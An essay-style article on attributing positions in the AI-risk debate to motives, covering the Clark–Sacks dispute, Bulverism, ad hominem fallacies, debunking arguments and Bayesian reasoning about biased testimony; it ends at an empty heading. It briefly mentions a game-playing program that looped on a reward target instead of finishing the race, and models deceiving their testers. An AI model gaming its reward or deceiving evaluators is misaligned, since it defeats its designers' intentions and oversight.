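# Explaining opponents' positions on AI by anxiety, greed or career incentives

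## What it means to explain a position by its holder's motives

A motive explanation cites a person's interests, emotions or temperament, instead of their reasons, to explain why they hold or state a position. Such explanations are common in the dispute over how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is. Some critics attribute warnings of catastrophe to an anxious temperament, fundraising or a desire for regulation that would hold back competitors. Others attribute optimism about AI to owning shares in it, earning a living from it or having a taste for risk. Such an explanation can be true and still have little bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

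### The exchange between Clark and Sacks

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a talk he had given at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. He described himself as optimistic about how far the technology would go and also "deeply afraid". He said that AI systems develop goals that do not quite match what their makers wanted, and that they have begun to contribute code to the tools that will train their successors. His example of a mismatched goal was a boat in a video game, which he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written about in 2016 when both worked at OpenAI. The program steering the boat earned points for hitting a barrel, so it hit the barrel again and again, set the boat on fire, and never finished the race. Clark asked AI companies to listen to the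 public's worries and urged the public to force the companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems, but he did not call for any specific bill.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a regulated firm shapes rules to its own advantage, for example to burden smaller rivals. Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

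Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things. He said it had backed California's SB 53, a law on transparency and whistleblowers, only because Congress had not acted, and that he would have preferred one federal standard with a threshold to protect start-ups. A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) added that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

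By then the argument was about Anthropic's conduct, and no longer about whether AI systems pick up goals that nobody intended, the subject of Clark's talk. The talk had partly provoked this, because it also explained opponents by their motives. Clark said that many people "desperately want to believe" that AI systems are harmless, and that some were spending a great deal of money to convince the public of it. The dispute over capture was still going in August 2026, when Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) covered another round.

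### A dispute with three sides

Clark's fear fits the high-risk view, which holds that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or permanent loss of human control. (Its opponents call it the doom view.) His version is mild, because he gives no probability and thinks the problem can be solved. Sacks argues for the accelerationist view, which holds that AI should develop quickly because the benefits of speed outweigh the risks. According to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, his stated reasons are that the United States is in a race with China and that a patchwork of state laws would slow the country down.

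A sceptic here means someone who thinks catastrophic AI risk is too small, remote or speculative to guide policy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* takes this position. It describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and holds that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. Some sceptics favour rapid AI development, while others want strict rules against harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about loans and jobs.

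*The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, similarly divides the debate into "doomers", "realists" and "boosters". Its main observation is that any two camps will agree against the third on some questions. Doomers and realists agree that boosters play down serious risks. Realists and boosters agree that extinction is a distraction. Boosters and doomers agree that progress is very fast, which realists deny. In the 2023 Munk Debate, Yann LeCun, who expected great benefits from AI, and Melanie Mitchell, who doubted that it could become an existential threat in the near term, argued together against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark.

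To a listener who expects two sides, someone who agrees with the industry on one question and with its critics on the next looks opportunistic, and the listener may assume the hidden motive is money or fear. This is most likely to happen to people who hold an unusual combination of views. One commenter on the post remarked that the position of Anthropic and OpenAI, that AI is very risky and that they should build it fast, sounds so strange that many people struggle to take it at face value. Sacks's choice of target is similarly puzzling. Leicht, in *The Devil You Know*, points out that AI safety advocates are perhaps the most pro-technology of the opponents Sacks and his allies face, which has left many observers wondering why Sacks and his allies criticize them the most.

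### The three steps

A motive explanation used against a position has three steps:

1. The person has the motive.
2. The motive produced the statement or the belief.
3. Listeners may therefore discount the claim, or dismiss it.

People usually argue for one of these and take the others for granted, yet each needs its own support.

A motive is easiest to establish where there are records, such as shareholdings, salaries and donations. Even then, the position has to serve the interest. Sacks's charge requires that Anthropic stand to gain from rules that burden start-ups. SB 53 is a poor example, because it applies to Anthropic, whose annualized revenue Amodei put at $7 billion, and exempts companies below a revenue threshold. Amodei is an interested witness, but anyone can check the threshold in the law. Anthropic might still have a different motive. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin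 Its AI Is Not Woke* notes that many critics of the industry think frightening talk serves AI companies by making them seem more valuable and powerful. Evidence of regulatory capture would not establish that motive.

A motive can have produced a statement only if it makes a difference to what people say. Every large AI developer would have the same interest in burdening small ones, but Anthropic was the only major laboratory to support SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI said afterwards that it could live with the law. The shared interest therefore does not explain why Anthropic acted differently. Clark and Amodei wrote about the burning boat in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, so the company's interests cannot have started their concern, though they may have sustained or amplified it. Both men already worked for an AI laboratory in 2016, so the date does not rule out the influence of other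 professional interests.

Even if Clark profited from every sentence of his talk, whether AI systems acquire unintended goals would still depend on the systems. C. S. Lewis coined the name Bulverism for assuming that an opponent is wrong and skipping to why they made the error. Discounting a claim is more modest than dismissing it, because the listener still looks for better evidence from someone else.

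The same steps apply to Sacks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI #138 Part 2*, accused Sacks in turn of fear-mongering for regulatory capture and attributed the attack to technology investors who want no rules. 404 Media remarked that Sacks's complaint would be more compelling from someone who was not shaping AI policy inside the White House. To support this kind of explanation, a critic would have to show which of Sacks's interests state laws threaten, that he would think otherwise without those interests, and that fifty sets of state rules would do less harm than he says. His being a venture capitalist partly establishes the first point. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic, has said that he is a partner in a firm that has invested in it, and his praise should be examined in the same way.

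### Insincerity, distortion and selection

A person's motives and position can be connected in different ways. An insincerity claim is the charge that a speaker does not believe what they say and says it for gain. A distortion claim is the charge that the speaker does believe it, but only because an interest or emotion has biased their judgement. In selection, people who already hold a view enter the jobs and groups that reward it, so their view and interest coincide even though the interest did not cause the view.

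Accusers do not always say whether they are claiming insincerity or distortion. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, offered two explanations of why Amodei warns about AI while building it: either he was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or he had a superiority complex and thought that only he could handle the technology. LeCun also called him deluded about the dangers. Dishonesty is an insincerity claim and delusion fed by vanity is a distortion claim. The two conflict, because a man cannot be deluded about a danger he is only pretending to see. Both also leave out the possibility that Amodei has a reason to do both, such as a belief that others will build the technology anyway and would take less care.

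Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has made both kinds of claim against the other side. *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'* (Kumar, 2025) reports an interview in which he accused many people at large companies of insincerity, saying that they understand the risk and are "downplaying the risk publicly". He said of his own years at Google that nobody can take a company's money without being influenced by its interests, which describes distortion, or at least self-censorship. In the same interview, transcribed in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he attributed much of the scepticism about neural networks to believers in an older, rule-based kind of AI whose "day is over". Before making this remark about their motives, he explained why he thinks their theory of understanding is wrong.

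After Sacks's post, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, asked AI safety organisations how many of their employees put the probability of catastrophe below 10%. He took the likely answer as a sign that the organisations filter evidence. Mowshowitz replied by asking why someone who thinks the danger is that small would want to work there. If he is right, selection would produce a uniform staff even if nobody's judgement had changed after they were hired. The same selection should apply to people who found or finance AI companies, since someone who expects the technology to fail or do great harm will tend to put their money elsewhere. Krishnan's point still partly holds, because people who already agree when they are hired may seldom hear a good objection, and this can distort their judgement later.

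The three accounts lead to different expectations about what an investigator would find:

| | Private view | When the view appears | When the interest ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Differs from the public statement | Stated when it begins to pay | The public statement changes |
| Distortion | Matches the public statement | After the interest arises | The belief may weaken |
| Selection | Matches the public statement | Before the person joins | The belief stays |

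Internal messages and sworn testimony can be evidence of what a person privately believes. So can actions they take at a loss and would be unlikely to take if they did not believe what they say. Amodei's statement may contain an example. He wrote that Anthropic gives up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. If so, this is some evidence that he means what he says about China, though the policy might also win favour in Washington. It is weaker evidence that he fears losing control of AI, which is a separate belief.

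Some people who have watched Clark vouch for his sincerity. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, read Sacks as saying that talk of safety is a commercial tactic, but judged from long experience of corporate talk that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon called their sincerity obvious. Roon works for a competitor and had little to gain from defending them, so the remark is stronger evidence than a friend's would be, though all AI companies share an interest in seeming to build something powerful. Such testimony is evidence against insincerity, but it doesn't rule out distortion or selection. Albergotti also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried but still thinks the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem.

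Real careers can be hard to fit into the table. Hinton spoke more openly about the dangers of AI after he left Google in 2023. He calls the story that he had been holding back "a myth" and says he left because he was 75 and could no longer program well, although leaving did free him to talk. He also says he should have seen the dangers much sooner. His beliefs and his freedom to state them seem to have changed in the same few years, so we cannot tell from the date of his departure which change led him to speak more openly.

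### Motives and values

Values are easy to mistake for motives. Suppose a woman opposes a pause in AI development because patients alive today would die waiting for new medicines, and her neighbour opposes it because he owns shares in an AI company. The woman can openly give the patients' deaths as a reason against a pause, and a listener can accept it or answer that people not yet born matter just as much. The neighbour's shares give him an interest in avoiding a pause, but they don't give a listener without shares any reason to oppose one. A rough test is whether the consideration would still count for someone in a different position from the speaker's. Many people have both reasons and interests, and a shareholder may care about the patients too.

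An early attempt to sort the AI camps, published in the *New York Times* in 2023 by Bruce Schneier, a writer on security, and Nathan Sanders, mixes these kinds of explanation. In *AI Risks*, Schneier describes the essay's method as decoding people's motives from their language, since some talk about AI in terms of safety, some in terms of ethics or integrity, and some in terms of security or economics. The essay identifies three factions. "Doomsayers" fear extinction, and some of them draw on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. "Reformers" worry about present discrimination and exploitation, often because they have experienced such treatment themselves. "Warriors" talk about terrorists and competition with China, some out of real concern for national security and others for money.

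Schneier and Sanders present three different kinds of thing as motives. Longtermism is a value, and one can argue with it. First-hand experience of discrimination is closer to evidence, since it puts a person in a position to know about a harm. Only the money is an interest. Schneier and Sanders also say that the doomsayers are sincere, but then suggest that Hinton and Bengio are deeply invested in the idea that their creations have no limits. This implies that the investment distorts their judgment, and the essay offers no evidence for that beyond the two men's careers. Readers cannot tell from the warriors' vocabulary which of them are sincere and which are motivated by money, because both would use the same words.

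Attributing a value can go wrong as well. A reader who commented on Schneier's site said he worried about AI because he thought human-level systems might arrive within ten years, not because of the far future. He and a longtermist would use much the same language, but if such systems turned out to be a century away, only the longtermist would still have the same reason to worry.

### Four explanations

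Four motive explanations are common. The usual one for optimism about AI is that people with shares, salaries or reputations in the field have reason to think well of it. Hinton gave a version of this when he told an interviewer, as Fortune reported, that short-term profits drive research for the owners of AI companies.

Critics who attribute warnings about AI to a motive usually cite fundraising or regulatory advantage, as Sacks did. A warning can advertise a product's power, attract donors, or build support for rules that suit the speaker. LeCun said in 2026 that chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026), which covered his dispute with Amodei over job losses. LeCun had by then founded his own AI company, AMI Labs.

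The remaining two explanations concern temperament. Anxiety is supposed to make people see catastrophe where there is only uncertainty. Clark made himself an easy target for this explanation by opening his talk with a child frightened of shapes in a dark bedroom, though he answered in advance that fear is appropriate when the shapes turn out to be real. Anxiety may also make people refuse to believe a frightening thought because they cannot bear it, which is close to what Clark said of his opponents. Critics attribute accelerationists' views to thrill-seeking, on the theory that someone who enjoys a gamble will underrate a danger that would stop other people. To support this, a critic would need to know how that person behaves around dangers unrelated to AI.

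## Whether a motive can count against a claim

Suppose a critic shows that Jack Clark profits from frightening people about AI, and that he does it for the profit. Philosophers disagree about whether this would be a reason to doubt what he says. Some hold that a motive never counts against a claim, while others think it sometimes does and try to say when.

### Bulverism

C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, made the best-known case that a motive cannot count against a claim. He published a short version of his essay "Bulverism" in a magazine in 1941 and read a longer one to the Socratic Club in 1944. A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* retells the essay's story of Ezekiel Bulver, an imaginary boy whose father argues that two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. His mother answers, "Oh, you say that because you are a man." The boy concludes that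 "refutation is no necessary part of argument", and that he only has to assume an opponent is wrong and explain the error. The father's claim is a theorem of geometry, so his being a man doesn't affect whether it is true.

Lewis argued that you must show that someone is wrong before you explain what led them to the mistake. He gave the example of a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance. A friend who suspects wishful thinking can learn nothing about the balance by studying the man's wishes, and has to check the sum. The man's wishes become relevant only if the sum is wrong, when they may help to explain the mistake. Wishes are a poor test of truth because, as Lewis pointed out, no universe could contradict everybody's wishes all the time. An investor who hopes that AI will cure diseases may be right, and so may a campaigner whose organisation would have to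 close if the danger went away.

Lewis was writing against Freudians, who traced beliefs to hidden complexes, and Marxists, who traced them to economic class. He asked them whether all beliefs are tainted by such origins or only some. If all are, Freudianism and Marxism are tainted too, and if they can still be true, so can their opponents' beliefs. If only some are, the critic needs a way to find out which, and Lewis thought the only way was to examine the reasoning.

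In the dispute about AI, too, people who attribute their opponents' views to financial interests usually have such interests themselves. An accelerationist who attributes warnings to the salaries that safety organisations pay usually has a salary himself, and a safety researcher who attributes optimism to share ownership depends on donors or an employer. If having an interest were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit the accusation as well. To avoid this, an accuser has to explain what is wrong with the other person's interest in particular.

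Lewis also distinguished the causes of a belief from reasons, which support it. A blow to the head might cause a belief without supporting it. He thought that a belief fully explained by causes is worthless, and he complained that Bulverists attribute only causes to their opponents' beliefs while claiming reasons for their own. But the same thing can be both a cause and a reason, and Lewis allowed for this by calling a reason a special kind of cause. (He went on to argue that reason must have a supernatural origin, but his rule about showing the error first does not depend on that.) Roger White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and supports it. The burning boat in Clark's talk could likewise be a cause of his concern and part of his evidence.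 Finding out what led someone to a belief therefore does not show that they lack a reason for it.

### The textbook fallacies

Logicians have several names for what Bulver's mother did. A person commits the genetic fallacy by judging a belief true or false by its origin alone. The philosopher Antony Flew wrote about the subject/motive shift, in which people stop discussing whether a claim is true and start discussing why somebody made it.

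The ad hominem fallacy is closely related. Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* defines it as attacking the character or circumstances of the person making an argument instead of trying to disprove the argument. In the abusive form, the critic points to a defect of character or competence. In the circumstantial form, the critic says the person's situation has probably biased them. Most motive explanations used as refutations are circumstantial.

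The attack can even be phrased as a compliment. In one of Lander University's examples, a politician defending his bill before a committee remarked that the previous speaker had too good a reputation as a lawyer to believe what he had just said. The politician was calling the lawyer insincere, which doesn't answer the lawyer's objections to the bill.

In the form called tu quoque, Latin for "you too", someone answers an accusation by making it against the accuser. Zvi Mowshowitz did this when David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. His criticism of Sacks may be fair, but concluding from it that Anthropic is innocent would be a fallacy, since both could be trying to capture the regulators.

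A personal attack is not a fallacy in itself. The claim that an executive is greedy, for example, may be true. It becomes a fallacy when a critic uses his greed to dismiss an argument he has given, because the greed is irrelevant to the argument. Even when a criticism is relevant, evidence that a source is likely to be wrong "is not evidence against the claim", as the philosopher James Cargile wrote in a remark that Lander University quotes. A stopped clock that reads noon, for instance, is not evidence for or against its being noon.

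### Arguments and testimony

The ban on personal attacks makes most sense for arguments, because listeners can examine an argument for themselves. With testimony, they often have to take someone's word. A lawyer who tells a jury that an eyewitness has very poor sight commits no fallacy, since the jurors were relying on the witness's eyes. Lander University, following the philosopher Merrilee Salmon, sets out the reasoning behind such trust: most of what this person says about the subject is true, this person makes a claim about it, so the claim is probably true. A speaker's motive can be a reason to doubt the first premise.

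Douglas Walton held that each ad hominem argument has to be evaluated in the context of its dialogue. Audrey Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, argues that philosophical work on testimony and bias can help to tell relevant attacks from irrelevant ones. She also warns that unconscious bias can make an attack seem effective even when the audience recognises that it is irrelevant. The research she cites includes a field experiment on whether employers favour job applicants with typically white names. This suggests a danger in explaining people's positions by their emotions. A listener who already thinks of young people or women as excitable may too readily believe that a warning about AI from one of them comes from anxiety.

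Public statements about AI often mix argument with testimony. In his talk, Clark based an argument on the boat, and outsiders can judge how well a program that misbehaves in a video game supports a conclusion about far more capable systems. He also said that AI systems had begun to contribute code to the tools that will train their successors. Outsiders learn mostly from Anthropic how much these systems contribute inside the company, so its interests matter more for that claim. The same is true when a start-up founder reports that his product has doubled his customers' output.

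Lewis's bank balance works as an example because anyone can do the sum. Nobody has produced a calculation of the risk of human extinction from AI that all the camps accept, and most people could not check one, so they have to decide whom to listen to. Aristotle, whom Lander University also quotes, thought that a speaker's character counts most where "exact certainty is impossible and opinions are divided". That describes the AI dispute well, although each camp can cite the remark to question its opponents' character.

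People commonly keep their opinion when someone disagrees with them by attributing a bias to that person. Nathan Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks how often it is rational to discount disagreement this way. As his title suggests, people may also have reason to attribute bias to themselves.

### Debunking arguments

Philosophers have also tried to say when the origin of a belief, as opposed to someone's report of it, should count against holding it. They call the resulting arguments debunking arguments. Guy Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, works with a schema of two premises and a conclusion:

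1. The causal premise: a certain process explains why the person holds the belief.
2. The epistemic premise: that process does not track the truth.
3. The conclusion: the person's belief lacks justification.

A process tracks the truth if it tends to produce a belief when the belief is true and not when it is false. Looking at a car in daylight tracks the truth about its colour, unlike guessing by coin toss. A debunker who concludes only that a person's belief is unjustified, leaving open whether it is true, does not commit the genetic fallacy. The argument still fails if the person has other good grounds for the belief.

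Kahane was discussing moral beliefs that evolution may have given us. But *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* quotes several philosophers who think the argument could work without evolution, though the paper itself maintains that some of the empirical details matter. David Enoch thinks any other causal explanation that does not involve tracking the truth would raise the same problem. If he is right, greed or fear could take evolution's place in the argument.

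The causal premise is hard to establish. Kahane calls it "an extremely ambitious empirical claim" and describes Nietzsche's and Peter Singer's historical explanations of morality as sketchy speculation. He allows that it may be enough to show that a process that does not track the truth is significantly more plausible than one that does. Someone who wants to debunk an AI executive's opinions would then not have to choose between money and vanity, but would still have to show that some such influence explains the opinions better than the executive's having understood the evidence. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* makes a related point about ethics. If people hold a belief partly because they recognised the facts, an account that mentions only other causes is incomplete, as it would be for a competent mathematician's beliefs about mathematics.

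An imaginary researcher, Ana, works for a charity that tries to prevent AI catastrophes. She holds the high-risk view, and a critic says she holds it because her job depends on it. The causal premise fails if she already held the view when she applied, since the link between her job and her view would then be due to selection. The epistemic premise looks stronger, because donors will pay her as long as they are worried, whether or not extinction is likely. If colleagues check her results, her job may reward her for being right about narrower matters, such as whether a particular model deceives its testers, but it gives her little incentive to discover that the charity is unnecessary.

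Ben owns shares in an AI company and believes that slowing AI down would cause more deaths than it would prevent. He may have bought the shares because he believed this, and then the causal premise fails for him too. The shares give him a reason to judge correctly whether the company's products work, because he will lose money if they don't. They give him much less reason to count the deaths of strangers correctly, or to be right about extinction, since he would not be alive to profit from a correct forecast.

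So a motive can lead someone to the truth on one question but not on another. Before using Ben's shares against him, a critic should ask which of his beliefs they would distort. Ben's belief also includes a moral judgement about how to weigh patients alive now against people who may never be born. To debunk that judgement, the critic would have to hold that there is a moral truth the shares could lead Ben away from, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one.

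If the critic establishes both premises against Ana, she needs some other support for her belief. But a reader who has studied the same experiments and found them convincing for his own reasons has no less reason to believe it. How much a motive should lower the confidence of someone who has not studied the experiments is a question of probability.

### Alexander's objections and exceptions

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, makes a more practical case against such arguments in Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments*. He raises four objections to reasoning of the form "people probably believe this only because they are biased, so we should ignore them".

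He first points out that everyone has biases in every direction. A critic could expect him to be conservative because he is a well-off straight white man, or liberal because he is an atheist Jewish psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. He imagines people supporting a moon colony because of science-fiction films or lobbying by Boeing, and opposing it because they dislike technology or innately prefer green forests. Finding a bias is even easier if the critic can make one up. Saying that anti-technology feeling makes people want technology companies regulated may only rename their opinion. The same objection applies to "doomerism" and "techno-optimism" when someone uses them to explain what people think about AI.

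Alexander next argues that people notice the biases that work against their own side and overlook those that favour it, a pattern related to what psychologists call the hostile media effect. Someone who thinks hostility to technology is everywhere can attribute any criticism of technology to that hostility without considering whether the criticism is right.

Alexander also finds it unclear what bias is and when it is bad. When a teacher and a plumber argue about cutting teachers' pay, the teacher has more at stake and seems the more biased. When King Edward and a Jew argue about whether to expel the Jews from England, the Jew has more at stake, but it would be terrible to discount his opinion for that reason. People with a great deal at stake also often know more. Alexander sees no clear principle for deciding when to trust them more and when less, and he expects most people to choose whichever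 suits their side. The same difficulty arises with an engineer at an AI laboratory, whose job gives her both her shares and her knowledge of the systems.

A commenter called Jiro suggests a principle that would settle some of these cases, which is that harm to the people affected matters to questions about what to do but not to questions of fact. The harm to a tobacco executive is irrelevant to whether cigarettes are dangerous, while the harm to people who would be expelled is a central consideration in whether to expel them. Applied to AI, this would mean that a patient's need for a new medicine is a reason against a pause but not evidence that AI is safe. Another commenter replies that people also try to prove facts to support what they want. That is true, so a critic should be more suspicious when a patient's need for the medicine leads them to feel confident that AI is safe.

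The last objection is that bias arguments are unproductive. Someone who learns that they might hold an opinion because of their upbringing can re-examine the opinion, but if it still seems right, they can do nothing more. They probably already knew about their upbringing.

Alexander nevertheless accepts bias arguments under certain conditions:

- They give the listener surprising information, such as that a drug's manufacturer carried out the study showing that it works.
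- The critic can quantify the bias, for example by showing that 90% of the people in a field belong to one political party.
- A less biased alternative exists, as when laboratories without links to drug companies have studied the same drug.
- A well-meaning friend raises the possibility in a private conversation.
- People apply the argument to themselves. Alexander suspects that he is biased against communism because many of the communists he met were nasty to him, so he looks for good communist arguments to read.

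These conditions exclude many familiar accusations about AI. Everyone who follows the debate knows that Sacks is a venture capitalist and that Anthropic sells AI, so repeating this adds nothing. A secret payment to a commentator who claims to be independent would be worth reporting. Sriram Krishnan asked for the sort of number Alexander wants when he asked about the views of safety organisations' employees, although selection in who works there could explain the answer. A less biased alternative is easier to find for some questions than for others. An outside laboratory can repeat a company's safety tests if it has access to the model, but it is hard to name anyone well informed about the chance of extinction who has no money, reputation or friendships at stake.

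Another reader of Slate Star Codex, encharitimone, proposes that anyone who alleges a bias should name a specific fact that the other person may have missed and say where to find it. The listener could then look it up, which answers Alexander's complaint that bias arguments lead nowhere.

Alexander's second and fourth objections are mainly about what happens when people exchange accusations, not whether a motive is evidence. An argument can be sound and still ruin a conversation. He cites a Gallup poll and an experiment with partisan viewers to show that people see bias against their own side, but he gives no comparable evidence that accusations of bias usually do more harm than good. His first objection is the most serious one for debunkers. Kahane allows them to succeed without proving a particular story, as long as some such story is likely. But Alexander shows how easily either side can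 invent one, and a story that anybody could invent does little to make the causal premise likely. Records of who paid whom, or of when a person's opinion changed, can do more.

### O'Neil's futurists and the defence of distrust

Some critics look at speakers' interests because they think arguments are often not meant to inform. In 2017 Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who writes about the harms of algorithms, sorted futurists into four types. She grouped them by whether they believed in the singularity, a point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and transforms the world, and by whether they were hopeful or worried about the future. She described the hopeful believers as mostly young or middle-aged white men who had never experienced oppression.

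Alexander complained that O'Neil told readers what to think about the future without giving any argument about it. As he read her, she rejected three of the types because privileged white men were prominent in them. She sided with the people who worry about the future but do not expect a singularity, because most of them were women, gay men or people of colour. Read that way, her article is a clear case of Bulverism.

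Benjamin Hoffman, another blogger, was at first persuaded, but his opinion of the article improved once he read it. O'Neil had said openly that she wanted to understand futurists' motives and backgrounds, however unscientifically, because she expected a political struggle over whose story of the future would win. Hoffman argued that most people have learned to hear abstract arguments as attempts to build a coalition. In his view, someone who cannot tell a good argument from a clever one takes a risk by listening to arguments, and may do better to ask whether the speaker is a friend or an enemy.

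Hoffman's main evidence was OpenAI. He thought that practically every credible argument about AI risk implied that OpenAI's original mission was the wrong thing to do, so anyone who used those arguments to predict the behaviour of people worried about AI would have been badly mistaken. He still found the habit of distrust sad, because it lets people avoid listening to anyone outside their own group, and he thought that those who deserve trust should find ways of proving it that are hard to fake.

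Readers of Hoffman's reply raised good objections. One pointed out that O'Neil had confidently taken a side and had not said she was unable to judge the arguments. The same reader thought she had attributed fixed characters to whole groups when she could have described incentives, for instance by saying that optimists are more likely to found companies and so to overrate technology. Another doubted the grouping, since many women and people of colour do worry about machines displacing humanity.

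Hoffman's defence works best for a listener who cannot judge the arguments and has no trustworthy expert to ask. Even that listener, by following the policy, would treat an opponent's true warning exactly like a false one. Lewis's question about whether all beliefs are tainted also applies here. If arguments are mostly bids for allies, then so is the argument for that view, and O'Neil's opponents would be entitled to ignore her article for the same reason her supporters ignore them.

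### Believing a claim and relying on a person

Motives matter directly when the claim is about what an organisation would do, as Hoffman's point about OpenAI was. Whether to let a particular company build the most powerful AI systems depends partly on how that company would behave, and what it stands to gain is some of the best evidence we have. Yann LeCun's suggestion that Dario Amodei thinks only he can handle the technology does not answer Amodei's warnings, but if true, it is a good reason not to leave him in charge of the technology.

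Conflict-of-interest rules have the same basis. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, and nobody has to prove first that she would decide it wrongly. She has not yet ruled, so there is no reasoning to check in the way Lewis's careful friend checks the sum. Similarly, people could cite Sacks's investments as a reason to object to his role in making AI policy and still accept everything he says about the cost of state laws.

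A person's motives can bear on whether a claim is true when the claim is about what that person will do. Suppose an AI company reports that its model has passed its safety tests, and promises to stop training the next one if that model fails them. Outsiders can repeat the tests, but they cannot check the promise in advance. If the next model does fail, the company may have a rival close behind it and investors waiting for a return, and these pressures make it less likely to stop. The same doubt applies when an accelerationist founder promises that his company will share the wealth from AI with everyone. An economist can examine his forecast of how much wealth there will be, but whether he gives any of it away will depend on what he wants then and on who can hold him to his word. He may also lose control of the company, so the motives of his board and investors matter too.

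## How much a known motive should lower a listener's confidence

A listener who has not studied the experiments on AI systems has to rely on people who have, and many of them gain something by what they say. According to probability theory, how much this should matter depends on what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different, which the listener can only partly infer from a motive.

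### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose an AI company has trained a new model, and a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. This 10% is the listener's prior, the probability they assign before hearing from anyone who has examined the model. It amounts to odds of 1 to 9. When somebody issues a warning, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

*odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio*

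The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would give the warning if the model were dangerous, divided by the probability that they would give it if the model were safe. It measures how strongly the warning supports the claim that the model is dangerous.

A tester with nothing to gain examines the model. She would warn the public with probability 0.9 if it were dangerous and, because she sometimes makes mistakes, with probability 0.1 if it were safe. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so her warning should raise the listener's odds of danger from 1:9 to 9:9, or from a 10% chance to a 50% chance.

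A campaigner whose organisation raises more money when people are frightened also warns with probability 0.9 if the model is dangerous, but with probability 0.6 if it is safe. His ratio is only 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 9, or a probability of about 14%. His warning is weaker evidence than the tester's only because he is more likely to warn when the model is safe. If he would warn with probability 0.9 in either case, the ratio would be 1 and the listener's confidence would stay at 10%.

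The calculation is the same whether the campaigner is lying or fear has distorted his judgement, and it can be the same even if money had no effect on him. An organisation that hires only easily alarmed people may issue as many false warnings as one that pays its staff to exaggerate. A critic who blames the salary may therefore be right about the 0.6 figure even if he is wrong about the cause.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for real speakers, and the result depends heavily on them. If the campaigner would warn about a safe model with probability 0.3, his warning raises the listener's estimate to 25%, but if the probability is 0.8, the estimate rises only to 11%. The listener cannot work out which figure to use just from knowing that he has a motive. A record of his past warnings about models that turned out to be harmless would help, but nobody could have a similar record for warnings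 of extinction.

### Back to the prior

As the campaigner's motive gets stronger, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1 but not below it. At worst, the listener should ignore his warning and return to the prior of 10%. Even if he would have given the warning anyway, that is not evidence that the model is safe.

A warning is evidence of safety only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the model is safe. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, give the example of a known liar, whose statements make the opposite more probable. An AI company might behave like this if it advertised the dangers of its harmless models to make them seem powerful and kept quiet about a dangerous one to avoid regulators. If it would warn with probability 0.2 about a dangerous model and 0.4 about a safe one, a warning would lower a listener's estimate of the probability of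 danger from about 10% to about 5%. Reassurance can likewise be evidence of danger if, for example, an executive holds press conferences about safety mainly when tests have gone badly. A critic who makes either accusation has to show that the speaker behaves this way, which a financial interest alone does not establish.

People often learn of a motive after they have believed the speaker. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, work through two such cases. In one, a woman advises a man who has no opinion about her company to invest in it. He trusts her, so his confidence rises from 50% to 99.5%. He then hears that she is a sociopath and gives her only a 50% chance of being reliable, and his confidence falls to 75%. In the other, a doctor advises a patient to give up smoking, and the patient then learns that the doctor smokes. The patient was 80% sure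 before the advice that giving up would be wise, so the discovery lowers her confidence only from 99.9% to 92%. An attack on the speaker has more effect on people who know little about the subject.

In both cases the advice still raises the listener's confidence. A listener who had already allowed for the speaker's interest should not discount the advice again. This supports Scott Alexander's condition that a bias argument should be surprising.

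A listener who returns to their prior may still have good reason to act. Someone who thinks a 10% chance of danger is too high for the company to release the model will still think so after dismissing the campaigner. But if the 10% came from the same campaigner's earlier warnings, they should discount those too. Likewise, an optimist whose low prior came from company announcements should discount those announcements.

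### Silence and statements against interest

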